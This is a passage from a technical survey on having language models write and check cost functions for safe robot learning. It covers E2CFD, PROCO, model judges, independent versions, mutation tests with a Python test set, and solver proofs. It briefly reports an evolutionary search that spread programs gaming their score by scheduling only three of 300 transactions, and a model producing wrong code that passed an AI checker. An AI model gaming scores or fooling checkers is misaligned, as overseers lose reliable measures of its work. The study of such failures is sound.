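Bae's results show the same problem in real data. Leaving out the provision for existing companies lowered the program's agreement with the records over all years only from 88.9 to 87.8 per cent. The overall figure also obscures the difficulty of borderline cases: the full program agreed with the records in 76.8 per cent of cases within 20 per cent of a revenue limit, compared with about 91 per cent of the rest. Similarly, most of a robot's states are far from the 0.3-metre boundary, so a cost function can score well even if it gets the boundary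 wrong.

Accuracy is more informative about a classifier whose errors are spread over many kinds of state, because a random test set will include some of those errors. But the measured accuracy applies only to data like the test data. If the robot learns to take routes that were rare in the test set, the classifier may be much less accurate on those routes. The test set can also miss small patches of errors entirely.

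### Which errors are easier to find

The readability of code helps with errors like the Push2 threshold. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) similarly argues that compliance staff can trace Python versions of legal texts back to the original provisions and test them piece by piece. One failed test can also expose a class of errors in code. If a function returns 0 for a robot touching a pillar, a programmer can look for the missing check, and adding it corrects the cost for every similar state. A classifier's mistake on one state is much less useful for predicting where else it will fail.

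Errors in cost code can be harder to find by sampling than a classifier's errors. If a mistake in the code affects one state in a thousand, a random sample of 100 states has only about a 10 per cent chance of including an affected state. If a classifier is wrong in 5 per cent of states, the same sample will almost certainly contain an error. Reviewers need trusted violation labels in both cases.

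Language models are unreliable code reviewers. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, automatic checks found every planted structural fault. When a set of 64 rules contained a rule that could never apply, model reviewers found it in only two or three cases out of ten. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) tested whether 14 models could tell if programs had faults such as memory errors. The models gave 1,217 wrong answers in 6,994 attempts. In 44 per cent of the failures, the model overlooked the inputs that caused the fault, and in 27 per cent it described the fault correctly but then dismissed it.

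Models can also flag too many correct programs as wrong. When Vaccarino and colleagues had models review their own logic programs, the models flagged all of the wrong programs but also 90.6 per cent of the correct ones, so the reviews gave almost no help in deciding which programs to trust. Over all the benchmarks, the attempted repairs broke 11.8 per cent of the programs that had been correct.

These experiments don't show how well people would do with a ten-line cost function, which is much easier to read than 64 interacting rules. Reading the code is probably the quickest way to find a wrong threshold or index. Labelled examples are more useful for finding a missing exception or a case the owner took for granted, because a reader can't see these in the code.

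## Choosing and refining cost code without violation labels

A language model can write ten cost functions for the same rule in a few minutes, but someone has to choose one. Eureka ranks reward functions by task score, but this doesn't work for cost functions because it would require a program that counts true violations, and a designer with that program would already have the cost function.

The cost that a candidate measures for its own robot is no substitute. In their work on *E2CFD*, Wang, Ma and colleagues define an ideal score for a trained policy π:

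F(π) = −n if J_C(π) > d, otherwise J_R(π)

Here J_C is the policy's cost, d the budget, J_R the reward and n a very large number. Every policy over the budget ranks below every policy within it, and the rest of the order depends on reward. The formula works if J_C comes from the true cost function. The table uses invented figures and a budget of 25 to show what could happen if each of three candidates for the robot owner's rule were used to measure its own J_C.

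| Candidate | Measured cost | True violating steps | Reward and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct test, d < 0.3 | 24 | 24 | 20 |
| Wrong unit, violation only within 3 mm | 1 | 180 | 26 |
| Always returns 0 | 0 | 190 | 27 |

The score ranks the candidates in exactly the wrong order. Giving more weight to measured cost would not help, because measured cost cannot be less than 0 under any cost function.

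### E2CFD: short training runs and a model-written score

E2CFD starts with a pool of cost functions, some written by a language model and some by people. The human-written ones can be rough, on the theory that a mediocre cost function takes little time to write even if a good one takes a lot. The model's prompt contains the task, the safety requirement, and the task's original reward and cost functions, which show the right variable names and coding style. E2CFD then follows the steps already described: a syntax check and manual review, brief training with each function, and a sum weighted by the agents' scores. The language model also writes the function that computes these scores, which the system can apply early in training or later. The system then trains an agent with the sum and keeps the sum only if this agent does better than the best one so far.

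A poor candidate usually gets less weight but stays in the weighted sum. Suppose one function is correct and has a weight of 0.8, and another always returns 0 and has a weight of 0.2. The sum is 0.8 times the correct function, so the second function only weakens the penalty. A candidate that raises false alarms does more damage, because they remain in the sum.

Wang, Ma and colleagues tested the method on one task, a version of the robot-and-goal task with hazards in fixed places. The robot started each episode at a random position, and the episode ended when it reached the goal. They used three random seeds and trained each agent for a million steps. The comparison was PPO, a standard learner that ignores cost. They tried two model-written scoring functions, A and B, each with early and late scoring:

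| Method | Episodes completed | Hazard exposures per episode | Training time relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 0.220 | 1.00 |
| E2CFD, A, late | 100% | 0.000 | 1.60 |
| E2CFD, A, early | 100% | 0.023 | 1.08 |
| E2CFD, B, late | 86.7% | 0.013 | 1.79 |
| E2CFD, B, early | 100% | 0.039 | 1.11 |

Hazard exposure fell from 22 per 100 episodes to at most 4, and early scoring achieved most of this reduction while adding little time. E2CFD had lower costs than five constrained learners at a budget of 10 and came closest to zero violations at a budget of 0.

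These results are weak evidence about choosing cost code when the true cost is unknown, because the prompt included the original cost function, which the model could have reproduced or adapted. The fixed hazards also made the task easier, since a robot can learn which parts of the floor to avoid even from a crude cost function.

With late scoring, scoring function A led to no exposures and a perfect completion rate, while B led to some exposures and failed on about one episode in eight. A designer can tell that A is better only from the exposure counts, which are violation labels. Having a model write the scoring function therefore leaves the designer choosing between scoring functions instead of cost functions.

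E2CFD doesn't test its functions in a constrained learner, either, since it trains on the sum of reward and cost:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + C(s, a)

With the plus sign, C must be negative for violations. A function like Push2's, which returns 1 for a violation, would reward the robot for breaking the rule. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the chosen functions would work with a Lagrange multiplier.

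### PROCO: checks against recorded data

PROCO, Xue and colleagues' method for learning from recordings, checks cost code without training a robot. It uses at most 100 states labeled as violations and a much larger set of recorded states known to be safe. For their experiments, Xue and colleagues made the safe set by deleting all violations from existing benchmark data. They argue that real recordings can similarly lack violations, because a human operator usually intervenes before a robot hits something.

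PROCO accepts a cost function only if the function flags all of the known unsafe states and between 10 and 30 per cent of the safe ones. Otherwise, PROCO gives the language model the percentage flagged and a request to be more or less conservative. If no function passes within ten queries, it uses the one that does best on the unsafe states and comes closest to the range on the safe ones. Ten rounds took about 12 minutes, compared with almost two hours for training the policy.

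The second test may look odd, since every flag on a safe state is a false alarm. A function that followed the rule exactly would flag none of them and fail. The purpose of the range is to make the model add a safety margin. For Push2, o4-mini needed three attempts:

| Version | Hazard limit | Pillar limit | Safe states flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 2% |
| Second | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 40% |
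| Accepted | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | 10–30% |

After the first attempt, the model moved the hazard and pillar limits out by 0.30 metres. After the second, it moved both halfway back, by 0.15 metres. The two limits stayed 0.15 metres apart. That difference depended on the model's guess about what counts as contact with a pillar, and nothing in the feedback could correct that guess.

### From flagged states to a safer policy

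The learner must also recognise states that are safe now but will inevitably lead to a violation, such as when a robot is driving towards a hazard too fast to stop. Recordings without violations never show the violation that follows such a state, so PROCO uses a *dynamics model*, a set of neural networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. It trains seven networks and keeps the best five. Starting from recorded states, it simulates one step with random noise added to the policy's action, and keeps the simulated branches that contain a flagged state. To be cautious, it treats a predicted state as unsafe if the cost function flags any of the five networks' predictions.

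PROCO then learns a *feasibility value* for each state and action. Leaving out its extra caution about the five predictions, the update is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{h(s), V(s′)}

where s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the lowest value of Q that any action can achieve there. Let h(s) be 1 if the cost code flags the state and −1 if it doesn't. A positive Q means that a violation is unavoidable.

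Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot can no longer stop before it enters a flagged state. The flagged state has a value of 1. One step earlier, the value is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8, and two steps earlier it is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.62. The value is still positive six steps before the flagged state, but at seven steps it is −0.04, so the robot looks safe although it cannot avoid the flagged state. Raising γ to 0.99 extends the warning to 68 steps.

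A safety margin helps because it puts flagged states closer to the point where the robot can no longer stop, so the dynamics model doesn't have to predict as far ahead. This matters most for navigation, where the model's predictions are less accurate. When Xue and colleagues simulated five steps instead of one, the average normalised cost over all tasks rose from 0.60 to 4.41, almost entirely because of the navigation tasks.

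### Results on 17 tasks

Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing methods for learning from recordings. They used 12 navigation tasks and five running tasks with a speed limit, and trained on the recordings without violations. Each entry below gives the result without PROCO and then with it:

| Method | Average cost | Average reward | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0 → 15 |
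| CAPS | 4.96 → 0.69 | 0.38 → 0.11 | 1 → 12 |
| LSPC | 6.99 → 1.44 | 0.38 → 0.19 | 2 → 8 |

A task counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1, which apparently allows up to ten violating steps per episode. The target in training was zero. On Push2 with the simplest robot, PROCO reduced FISOR's cost from 6.61 to 0.30 and its reward from 0.27 to 0.12.

The loss of reward is large. Rewards are scaled so that the worst recorded episode scores 0 and the best scores 1. On the two tasks in which a car-like robot presses buttons, FISOR with PROCO scored −0.03 and 0.00, about as low as the worst recordings. A robot that hardly does its task has fewer chances to break a rule, so some of the improvement in safety probably came from doing less. It can't all have come from this, because on a running task, for instance, the cost fell from 16.13 to 0.00 while the reward was still 0.48.

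Xue and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version of FISOR with PROCO | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Simulated data also used for learning the reward | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| No noise in the simulated actions | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Cost code not applied to the recordings | 1.01 | 0.17 |
| No dynamics model | 1.27 | 0.19 |
| No checks or feedback on the cost code | 1.45 | 0.15 |
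| No request for a safety margin | 1.51 | 0.17 |

Even without checks or feedback, the average cost was 1.45, far below the 10.70 of FISOR alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining any reasonable cost function with the dynamics model. Checking and revising the code lowered the average further, to 1.35 with up to one round, 0.90 with up to five and 0.60 with up to ten. Individual results varied a lot, though. On Push2 with the car-like robot, the cost rose from 1.19 without revisions to 3.77 with up to five rounds, then fell to 0.04 with up to ten.

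This experiment removed the test on unsafe states and the test on safe states together, so it can't show how much of the benefit depended on the 100 violation labels. The choice of language model also made some difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an average cost of 0.61, did about as well as o4-mini, but DeepSeek R1 did worse, with an average of 0.97.

### What a flagged share leaves open

The percentage of safe states that a function flags measures how much it forbids, but not whether it forbids the right things. Suppose the model mistakes the box readings in Push2 for hazard readings. The robot is often near the box, so the function might flag 60 per cent of the safe states. When told that this is too conservative, the model reduces the distance threshold until the function flags 20 per cent. The function now passes the second test but still ignores hazards. A function based on almost any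 sensor reading that varies could pass the test in the same way, because moving the threshold changes the percentage.

The known unsafe states would probably expose this mistake, since most would show the robot near a hazard or pillar but away from the box. However, Xue and colleagues treat these states as optional, and without them the procedure would not distinguish the faulty function from a correct one.

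Checking a function against unsafe states also can't show that it forbids too much. For example, a function might test for hazards and pillars correctly but also return 1 when the robot touches the box. It would flag every known violation, and a suitable threshold would keep the share of flagged safe states below 30 per cent. But the robot has to push the box, so it could no longer do its task. The low reward would hint at the problem, but the hint would be easy to overlook when correct functions also lead to low rewards.

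The right percentage of states to flag also depends on the recordings. If the recorded robot always stayed two metres from hazards, a sensible margin would flag almost nothing, and the feedback would lead the model to forbid more and more of the floor. If the robot often drove close to hazards, a sensible margin might flag 40 per cent. Xue and colleagues rejected the second Push2 function for flagging that many states, but that percentage alone doesn't show that its margins were wrong.

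Reporting a separate percentage for each part of the rule would be more informative. The first Push2 function used the exact hazard limit, and the safe data contained no violations, so presumably the pillar test produced nearly all of its flags. A report of "hazards 0 per cent, pillars 2 per cent" would have shown which margin was missing.

### Asking about disagreements

Another option is to generate several cost functions independently and check the cases where they disagree, since at least one of them must be wrong there. Agreement is only weak evidence that they are correct, because they can share a mistake, as Vaccarino and colleagues' logic programs did.

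*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses this idea to choose the weights in a reward function. A language model first proposes quantities that the reward might depend on. The method then generates trajectories by choosing random values for these quantities, and looks for pairs that the remaining candidate functions rank differently. A person or a language model says which trajectory in each pair is better, and the method discards the candidates that ranked the pair the other way. Many of the trajectories would be physically impossible, but comparing them still helps narrow down the candidates.

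This could suit cost code well, because the owner can judge a violation without anyone having to cause one. For example, the first and the accepted Push2 functions disagree about a robot 0.50 metres from a pillar. The owner could say whether that is too close, which would settle a point that three rounds of percentages did not address. But the questions would not cover pillars if every candidate function ignored them.

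Good demonstrations offer another way to compare candidates. *PROF* (2025), a method for learning from recordings, ranks reward functions by whether they give an expert's trajectory at least as much reward as the other trajectories, and more than a copy of that trajectory with random noise added. The corresponding test for a cost function is whether it assigns a higher cost to the noisy copy than to the original. A function that always returns 0 would fail. But noise also makes movements jerky, so a function that penalises jerkiness and ignores hazards could pass.

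### Ranking episodes

People can also compare whole episodes, which is easier than labelling every step. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian et al., 2025) describes a system for a racing game in which a vision-language model makes these comparisons. The model looks at videos and driving data from two trained agents and picks the better one. After it has compared every pair, the system ranks the agents, and a person comments only on the winner. This method produced agents competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level racing agent whose reward function experts had refined over a long time.

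The system also reuses old comparisons to discard new reward functions before training. It calculates

σ = (2P − N)/N

where N is the number of past comparisons and P is the number in which the new function prefers the same agent as the judge. If they agree on 80 out of 100, σ is (160 − 100)/100 = 0.6. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and −1 means complete disagreement. The same filter would work on cost functions, with the lower cost counting as the preference. It would also catch a function that always returns 0, as long as ties didn't count as agreement.

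However, rankings don't determine where a violation begins. Suppose the robot comes within 0.2 metres of a hazard in one episode, 0.4 in another and 0.7 in a third, and a person ranks the episodes from worst to best in that order. If the rule sets a limit of 0.3 metres, the correct function gives the last two episodes a cost of 0. A function with a limit of 0.6 metres could give all three different costs that match the person's ranking. Selection by ranking would favour this function, even though its limit is twice as strict as the rule. To find the right limit, someone has to say which episodes broke the rule.

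People also agree less about how a robot behaves than about whether it finished its task. In a small rating study in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two raters' judgments correlated at 0.83 for task completion but only 0.54 for natural movement. Ranking therefore probably works better for clear events, such as knocking over a vase, than for instructions such as "be careful near people".

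### Language models as judges

A language model can make these judgments much more cheaply. For task rewards, its judgments can work nearly as well as a trusted score. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced two almost identical methods, one that chooses reward functions by a model's rating of task completion and one that chooses them by the benchmark's own reward. Over 21 tasks, the version using the benchmark's reward ranked first and the one using the model's rating ranked second, ahead of the published methods. The model doing the rating received numerical data on the robot's state as well as images.

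Safety is often easier to judge by comparison. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trains agents that use software tools, asks a judge which of two attempts at the same task is safer. Judging one attempt alone would require a fixed standard that applies to very different tasks. Comparisons avoid the need for a fixed standard, but cost code has to define one.

A judge can also do well in a test and fail in training. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), a model compared attempts to land a simulated spacecraft on the left, a requirement that the usual reward omits. Before training, the judge preferred the left landing in 98 per cent of test pairs. But almost every attempt early in training ended in a crash, and the descriptions given to the judge omitted speed and whether the legs had touched the ground. The judge couldn't distinguish a near-landing from a violent impact, and the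 agent never learned to land. With revised descriptions, 99 per cent of landings were on the left, but the agent landed in only 27 per cent of attempts, compared with 81 per cent for the usual reward.

A judge of cost code could have the same problem if its test contains only obvious cases, such as a collision and a wide detour. Early in training, most comparisons would be between two robots that both drive through hazards.

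Judges sometimes write code. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), several small models were poor at comparing paths on a grid because they couldn't count how often each path visited the goal. GPT-4.1 wrote a short Python program to count the visits and was right on all 100 test pairs. A judge that writes code to count violations has effectively written another cost function. This second function can catch mistakes in the first, but if the rule is ambiguous, both may misinterpret it in the same way.

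A model can also compare the code directly with the rule. In *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (Bayat, Abate and colleagues, 2025), one copy of GPT-4o turned descriptions of obstacles and targets into code and another checked the result. This raised the number of correct programs from 34 to 39 out of 60, and the checker blocked most of the wrong ones. Bayat and colleagues limited feedback to two rounds because, in longer exchanges, the first model sometimes produced wrong code that looked valid to the checker. Cost code could have the same fault if a system keeps revising it until a judge approves it.

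### LEARN-Opt: metrics derived from the task description

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) introduces LEARN-Opt, which is designed to work without the task score that Eureka needs. LEARN-Opt receives a plain-language description of the robot and its goal. One model call proposes a measure of success, and other calls write one program to calculate it and a second to rank the candidate reward functions by it. LEARN-Opt repeats this process to create three separate analysers. After each round of training, each analyser selects a reward function, and the one selected most often becomes the basis for the next round.

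Cardenoso and Caarls compared LEARN-Opt with Eureka on five robot tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1-nano. They did ten complete runs of each system per task and gave Eureka a hand-written metric. The best reward functions from LEARN-Opt were about as good as Eureka's or better. But for both systems, the average reward function did worse than the one supplied with the simulator.

A trusted metric also improved the average results. With LEARN-Opt's reward functions, a four-legged robot ran at an average speed of 5.30 when the system used its own metrics and 7.01 when it was given the real metric, close to the 7.04 achieved with the simulator's reward function. Cardenoso and Caarls recommend running the system several times and keeping the best result. However, they used the real metric to identify the best of the ten runs, so this "unsupervised" method still needed a trusted metric for the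 final selection.

For a goal such as running forward, a metric is easy to derive from the text because speed is already in the data. For a prohibition, the metric would have to count violations, so each analyser would have to write the missing cost function. Voting would help if the analysers' mistakes were independent. If three analysers each had a 20 per cent chance of choosing wrongly, the majority would then be wrong only about 10 per cent of the time. If they all misread the rule in the same way, the majority would still be wrong 20 per cent of the time.

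### Revising one program or sampling many

Eureka, E2CFD and PROCO all improve earlier programs. The alternative is independent sampling, in which the model writes each program from scratch. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found that studies often make revision look better than it is. They examined *evolutionary search*, in which a model revises the best programs so far, on three computer-systems tasks and two mathematical ones. Each revision used about six times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) as a fresh program, because the prompt had to include earlier programs, so comparing equal numbers of programs gave evolutionary search a much larger token budget.

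Given the same number of tokens, evolutionary search beat independent sampling by 5 per cent or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on the same geometry problem, the margin was 23 to 28 per cent. A good solution to that problem could be improved many times. The advantage also depends on the language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolutionary search beat independent sampling by an average of 30 per cent on the three systems tasks.

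*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) studies a task closer to writing cost code, and its results favour revision. A model chose what an agent observes and wrote its reward function. Evolutionary search reached success rates of 55 and 67 per cent on two robot tasks, while independent samples averaged 21.5 and 10.9 per cent, and even the best of 30 samples was far behind. Thirty may be too few for a fair comparison, since sampling takes much less compute, but the gap is large. Comparisons also need many runs. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), one search method was ahead on a geometry problem after a single run, but another was ahead when each could keep the best of 40 runs.

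All these studies used a score to guide the search, and a long search can do harm if the score is flawed. In one of Oved and colleagues' tasks, programs had to schedule 300 transactions. The best program scored five times as high as the independent samples by scheduling only three. In one run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this trick, because the search kept copying high-scoring programs. After Oved and colleagues excluded such programs, the advantage over independent samples shrank from 406 per cent to 2 per cent. A search for cost code that rewarded low measured cost would similarly spread functions that miss violations.

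Revision also tends to preserve mistakes that the feedback doesn't mention. The three Push2 functions read the same parts of the observation and differ only in their thresholds, margins and names. If the first had mixed up the box and hazard readings, a request to be "a little more conservative" would most likely have produced a new threshold for the wrong readings. Ten programs written from scratch are more likely to differ in which readings they use, and a person can then examine the states where their outputs differ.

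## Testing and verifying cost code before training

Testing a cost function takes seconds or minutes, while training a robot with it can take hours. Training is also a poor test of the code, because a low measured cost can mean either that the robot follows the constraints or that the code misses violations.

People checked reward and cost functions by hand before language models wrote them. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) proposed eight sanity checks for these functions, applied them to 19 publications on self-driving cars, and found several common design faults. Automatic systems often check much less. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot behaviour, describes Code-as-Monitor, in which a model writes code that monitors a robot for constraint violations. The system tests each program before use only to confirm that it runs. Neither Code-as-Monitor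 nor ReKep, which also uses model-written constraints, checks whether the constraints match what the task requires.

### Execution checks

The weakest test is to call the function on a few hundred states and confirm that it always returns a finite number of the right type. LEARN-Opt does this for reward code. If a simulator runs 1,000 copies of the robot at once, the function must return 1,000 costs, but a version written for a single robot may return only one. For a binary cost, the test can also reject anything other than 0 or 1.

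None of this tests whether the cost is right. A function that always returns 0 passes every execution check.

### States with known answers

A stronger test uses states whose correct cost someone has worked out from the rule. The most useful states are just on either side of a boundary. In Push2, a hazard 0.29 metres away gives a radar reading of (3 − 0.29)/3 = 0.903 and should have a cost of 1. At 0.31 metres the reading is 0.897 and the cost should be 0. A function that passes both tests must have its limit between 0.29 and 0.31 metres, at least in that direction, whereas a function with almost any limit would pass tests at 0.05 and 2 metres.

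If the code has a safety margin that starts at 0.45 metres, the tests should use distances of 0.44 and 0.46 metres. A rule with several parts needs a pair of tests for each part, with the other parts satisfied. For example, a test that places the robot close to a hazard and far from every pillar can catch code that wrongly joins the two distance checks with `and`. Rules that depend on past events need tests with short sequences of steps. For "do not step on lava after touching water", the steps lava, water, lava should cost 0, 0 and 1, and lava should cost 0 again after a reset.

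Placing a hazard in the simulator and recording the observation is safer than calculating the readings by hand. If the prompt describes the observation wrongly, for instance by swapping hazards and pillars, hand-calculated tests will contain the same mistake as the code.

### What a clean sample proves

Testers can also draw known violations at random and count how many the code misses. If the code misses a share p of all violations, the chance that it flags n random ones without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

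p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the cost code catches all 100 violations in a sample, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its miss rate is below about 2.95 per cent. Lowering that bound to 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 violations without a miss.

The bound applies only to states like those in the sample. If none of the 100 violations involves a pillar, the code could miss every pillar collision. The sample must also contain states that were not used to revise the code. PROCO tests up to ten versions against the same unsafe states, so a version may pass partly because the procedure kept revising the code until one did. Measuring false alarms requires a separate sample of permitted states.

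Code that passes every random test can still fail on rare inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write 69 versions of a missile-defence program, using the specification from a 1986 experiment with human programmers. Of these, 48 passed 200 random tests, which puts the upper bound on each one's failure rate at 1.5 per cent. On a million further inputs, 21 of the 48 failed at least once. The worst failed on 10,469 inputs, or about 1 per cent, which is within the bound. Another 18 failed on between 100 and 1,000 inputs. A program that fails on 400 inputs in a million has a 92 per cent chance of passing 200 random tests, so hand-picked boundary cases are worth adding even when random samples are plentiful.

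### Properties that must hold everywhere

*Metamorphic testing* checks how a program's output changes when its input changes, so it doesn't require knowing the correct outputs. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a factorial program, whose output for n + 1 should be n + 1 times its output for n.

Two such properties suit the owner's rule:

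- Moving a hazard closer to the robot never lowers the cost.
- Moving an object that the rule doesn't mention never changes the cost.

The first test should move a hazard closer to the robot while the robot stays still, and check that the cost doesn't fall. Moving the robot towards the hazard instead could take it away from a nearer one, and then the cost should fall. Tests like this need no labelled states, so a computer can run them on thousands of states. But a function that always returns 0 would pass them, so the code also needs to be tested on states whose correct cost is known.

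Language models can write property checks, though not always well. *HarnessLLM* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways for a model to test faulty programs. The model either wrote inputs with their expected outputs, or wrote a program that generated inputs and checked the outputs, for example by confirming that a sorted list was in order. With Qwen3-32B, checking programs raised the share of bugs found from 49 to 69 per cent on basic Python problems, but lowered it from 67 to 55 per cent on competitive programming problems. On the harder problems, about a third of the checking programs failed the correct solution. A smaller model trained for the purpose found slightly more bugs with checking programs on all three benchmarks. A distance rule has much simpler properties, which a person can check in a minute.

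### Independently written versions

If a rule has only one correct reading, disagreements between independently written cost functions reveal mistakes, and the rate of disagreement gives a minimum error rate. In *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) proved that the chance of two programs disagreeing on a random input is at most twice the chance that a single program is wrong. If two versions of a cost function disagree on 4 per cent of states, their average error rate must be at least 2 per cent.

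They tested 16 language models on two sets of Python problems, with ten programs per problem and 1,000 inputs. Disagreements among the programs revealed about two-thirds of the problems on which a model made errors. For GPT-4o, comparing two programs revealed 33 to 40 per cent of these problems, and comparing 50 revealed just over 80 per cent. When all ten programs agreed, the average error was still 19 per cent on one set (30 per cent overall) and 5 per cent on the other (11 per cent overall).

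One reason is that programs often share mistakes. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, two or more versions failed together on 429 of the million inputs, while independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. Many versions made the same geometrical mistake, even across programming languages and models from different companies. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

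*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern across 12 models and 224 programming problems. On ordinary inputs, 66 per cent of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases such as maximum values, 72 per cent did, which is a problem for cost code because its hard cases are also at boundaries. Taking a majority vote of five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 per cent. This was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have given, and only 24 per cent when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt made little difference.

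Versions of the cost code from several models are better than several versions from one. Voting can help, and Ron and colleagues found that majority votes of three programs failed on an average of 131 inputs, compared with 387 for single programs. For cost code, though, asking a person about the states where the versions disagree is more useful than voting.

### Planted errors and a worked test set

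*Mutation testing* measures how good a set of tests is by planting errors in the code and counting how many the tests catch. It is more demanding than coverage, the share of the code's lines that the tests execute. *Ockhamareto* (2026), a method for training models to write tests, gives no reward for coverage, because a test can execute a line while checking only that the function returned something.

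The following test set is for a robot with Push2's sensors and the rule "Stay 0.3 metres from hazards". The rule doesn't apply to pillars or the box. A correct function returns 1 if `max(observation[-48:-32]) > 0.90` and 0 otherwise.

```python
def scene(*objects):
    obs = [0.0] * 48          # nothing within 3 metres
    start = {"hazard": 0, "pillar": 16, "box": 32}
    for kind, direction, d in objects:
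        obs[start[kind] + direction] = (3 - d) / 3
    return obs

for k in range(16):
    near, far = ("hazard", k, 0.29), ("hazard", k, 0.31)
    assert get_cost(scene(near)) == 1              # test A
    assert get_cost(scene(far)) == 0               # test B

# Test C: bring a hazard closer, 1 cm at a time
costs = [get_cost(scene(("hazard", 4, cm / 100)))
         for cm in range(300, -1, -1)]
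assert costs == sorted(costs)

# Test D: add a pillar or the box 0.1 m from the robot
for kind in ("pillar", "box"):
    for k in range(16):
        for d in (0.29, 0.31):
            h = ("hazard", 4, d)
            assert get_cost(scene(h, (kind, k, 0.1))) == get_cost(scene(h))
```

Here are seven planted errors and the tests that catch each one:

| Planted error | Caught by |
|---|---|
| Always returns 0 | A |
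| Uses `<` instead of `>` | A, B, C |
| Compares readings with 0.30 instead of 0.90 | B |
| Starts the list of hazards one place late | A, D |
| Ignores readings above 0.95 as sensor faults | C |
| Reads pillars as well as hazards | D |
| Adds up the hazard readings instead of taking the largest | None |

Each of the four tests catches at least one error. The shifted list affects only one of the 16 directions, so Test A catches it only because it tries them all. Test C catches the function that discards high readings and so would treat a robot within 15 centimetres of a hazard's centre as safe.

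The last error survives because every test has only one hazard, and the sum of one reading is the same as the largest. With two hazards 1.5 metres away in different directions, each reading is 0.5 and the sum is 1.0, so the faulty function raises a false alarm. One more line fixes the test set:

```python
assert get_cost(scene(("hazard", 0, 1.5), ("hazard", 8, 1.5))) == 0
```

Some planted errors that the tests miss don't need a new test. Replacing `>` with `>=` would also get past these tests, but it changes the cost only at exactly 0.3 metres. Nogueira and colleagues' carefully built tests caught 86 per cent of planted errors on average, and some of the missed errors had no visible effect on the output. Planting errors won't reveal a case that nobody thought of, such as the robot pushing the box into a vase.

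### Proving that code matches a formula

Tests cover a limited number of states, but a proof can cover all of them. An *SMT solver* is a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas and can often prove that there are none. For the hazard rule, a tester can ask it for 16 distances dᵢ between 0 and 3 metres at which exactly one of these statements is true:

- The code's test: the largest reading rᵢ is above 0.90, where rᵢ = (3 − dᵢ)/3.
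- The specification: at least one distance dᵢ is below 0.3.

If the code is correct, the solver proves that no such distances exist. If the code adds up the readings, the solver returns a counterexample, such as two hazards at 1.5 metres. (This treats readings as exact numbers and ignores rounding.)

However, someone has to translate the rule into the specification. If the owner meant 0.3 metres from the hazard's edge and the specification measures from its centre, the proof is valid but the robot can still break the rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that nobody can check directly whether a formal policy matches the text it came from, because natural language is ambiguous. Some systems leave the translation to a language model. In *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (2025), the model writes a specification from an instruction, then writes robot code to match it, and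 a solver compares the two. *VeriGuard* (2025) similarly derives both the code and the conditions it must meet from one request, so misreading the request would affect both.

Proofs can still reduce what people have to check. In *interwhen* (2026), a model turns a written policy into a specification, then writes checking code in Lean and a proof that the code matches the specification. People only need to compare the specification with the policy and look for conflicting rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) splits this kind of comparison in two. *Coverage* means that every requirement in the text has at least one formal rule, and *faithfulness* means that every formal rule has a basis in the text. A Push2 specification that omits the pillars fails on coverage, and one that forbids touching the box fails on faithfulness.

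### BarrierBench

Solvers can also check whether a system will stay out of a forbidden region, which depends on how it moves. The usual proof is a *barrier certificate*, a function B of the state x that meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 wherever the system can start.
- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
- B never increases from one step to the next. (For continuous motion, B must be decreasing wherever it equals 0.)

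A system that starts where the function is at or below 0 can then never reach an unsafe state. This sign convention is the reverse of the earlier one, in which the barrier functions φ were positive in safe states.

*BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can find such functions for 100 systems, 68 of which also needed a controller. One system has two variables and starts with x₁ between 0.1 and 0.4 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.55. Its unsafe region has x₁ between 0.45 and 0.5 and x₂ between 0.6 and 1. The model proposed B = x₁² + x₂² − 0.5. The largest value of B in the starting region is 0.16 + 0.3025 − 0.5 = −0.0375, and the smallest in the unsafe region is 0.2025 + 0.36 − 0.5 = 0.0625. The equations of motion simplify to a new x₁ of −0.01x₂ and a new x₂ of 0.01x₁, so each step brings the system 100 times closer to the origin and B can't increase.

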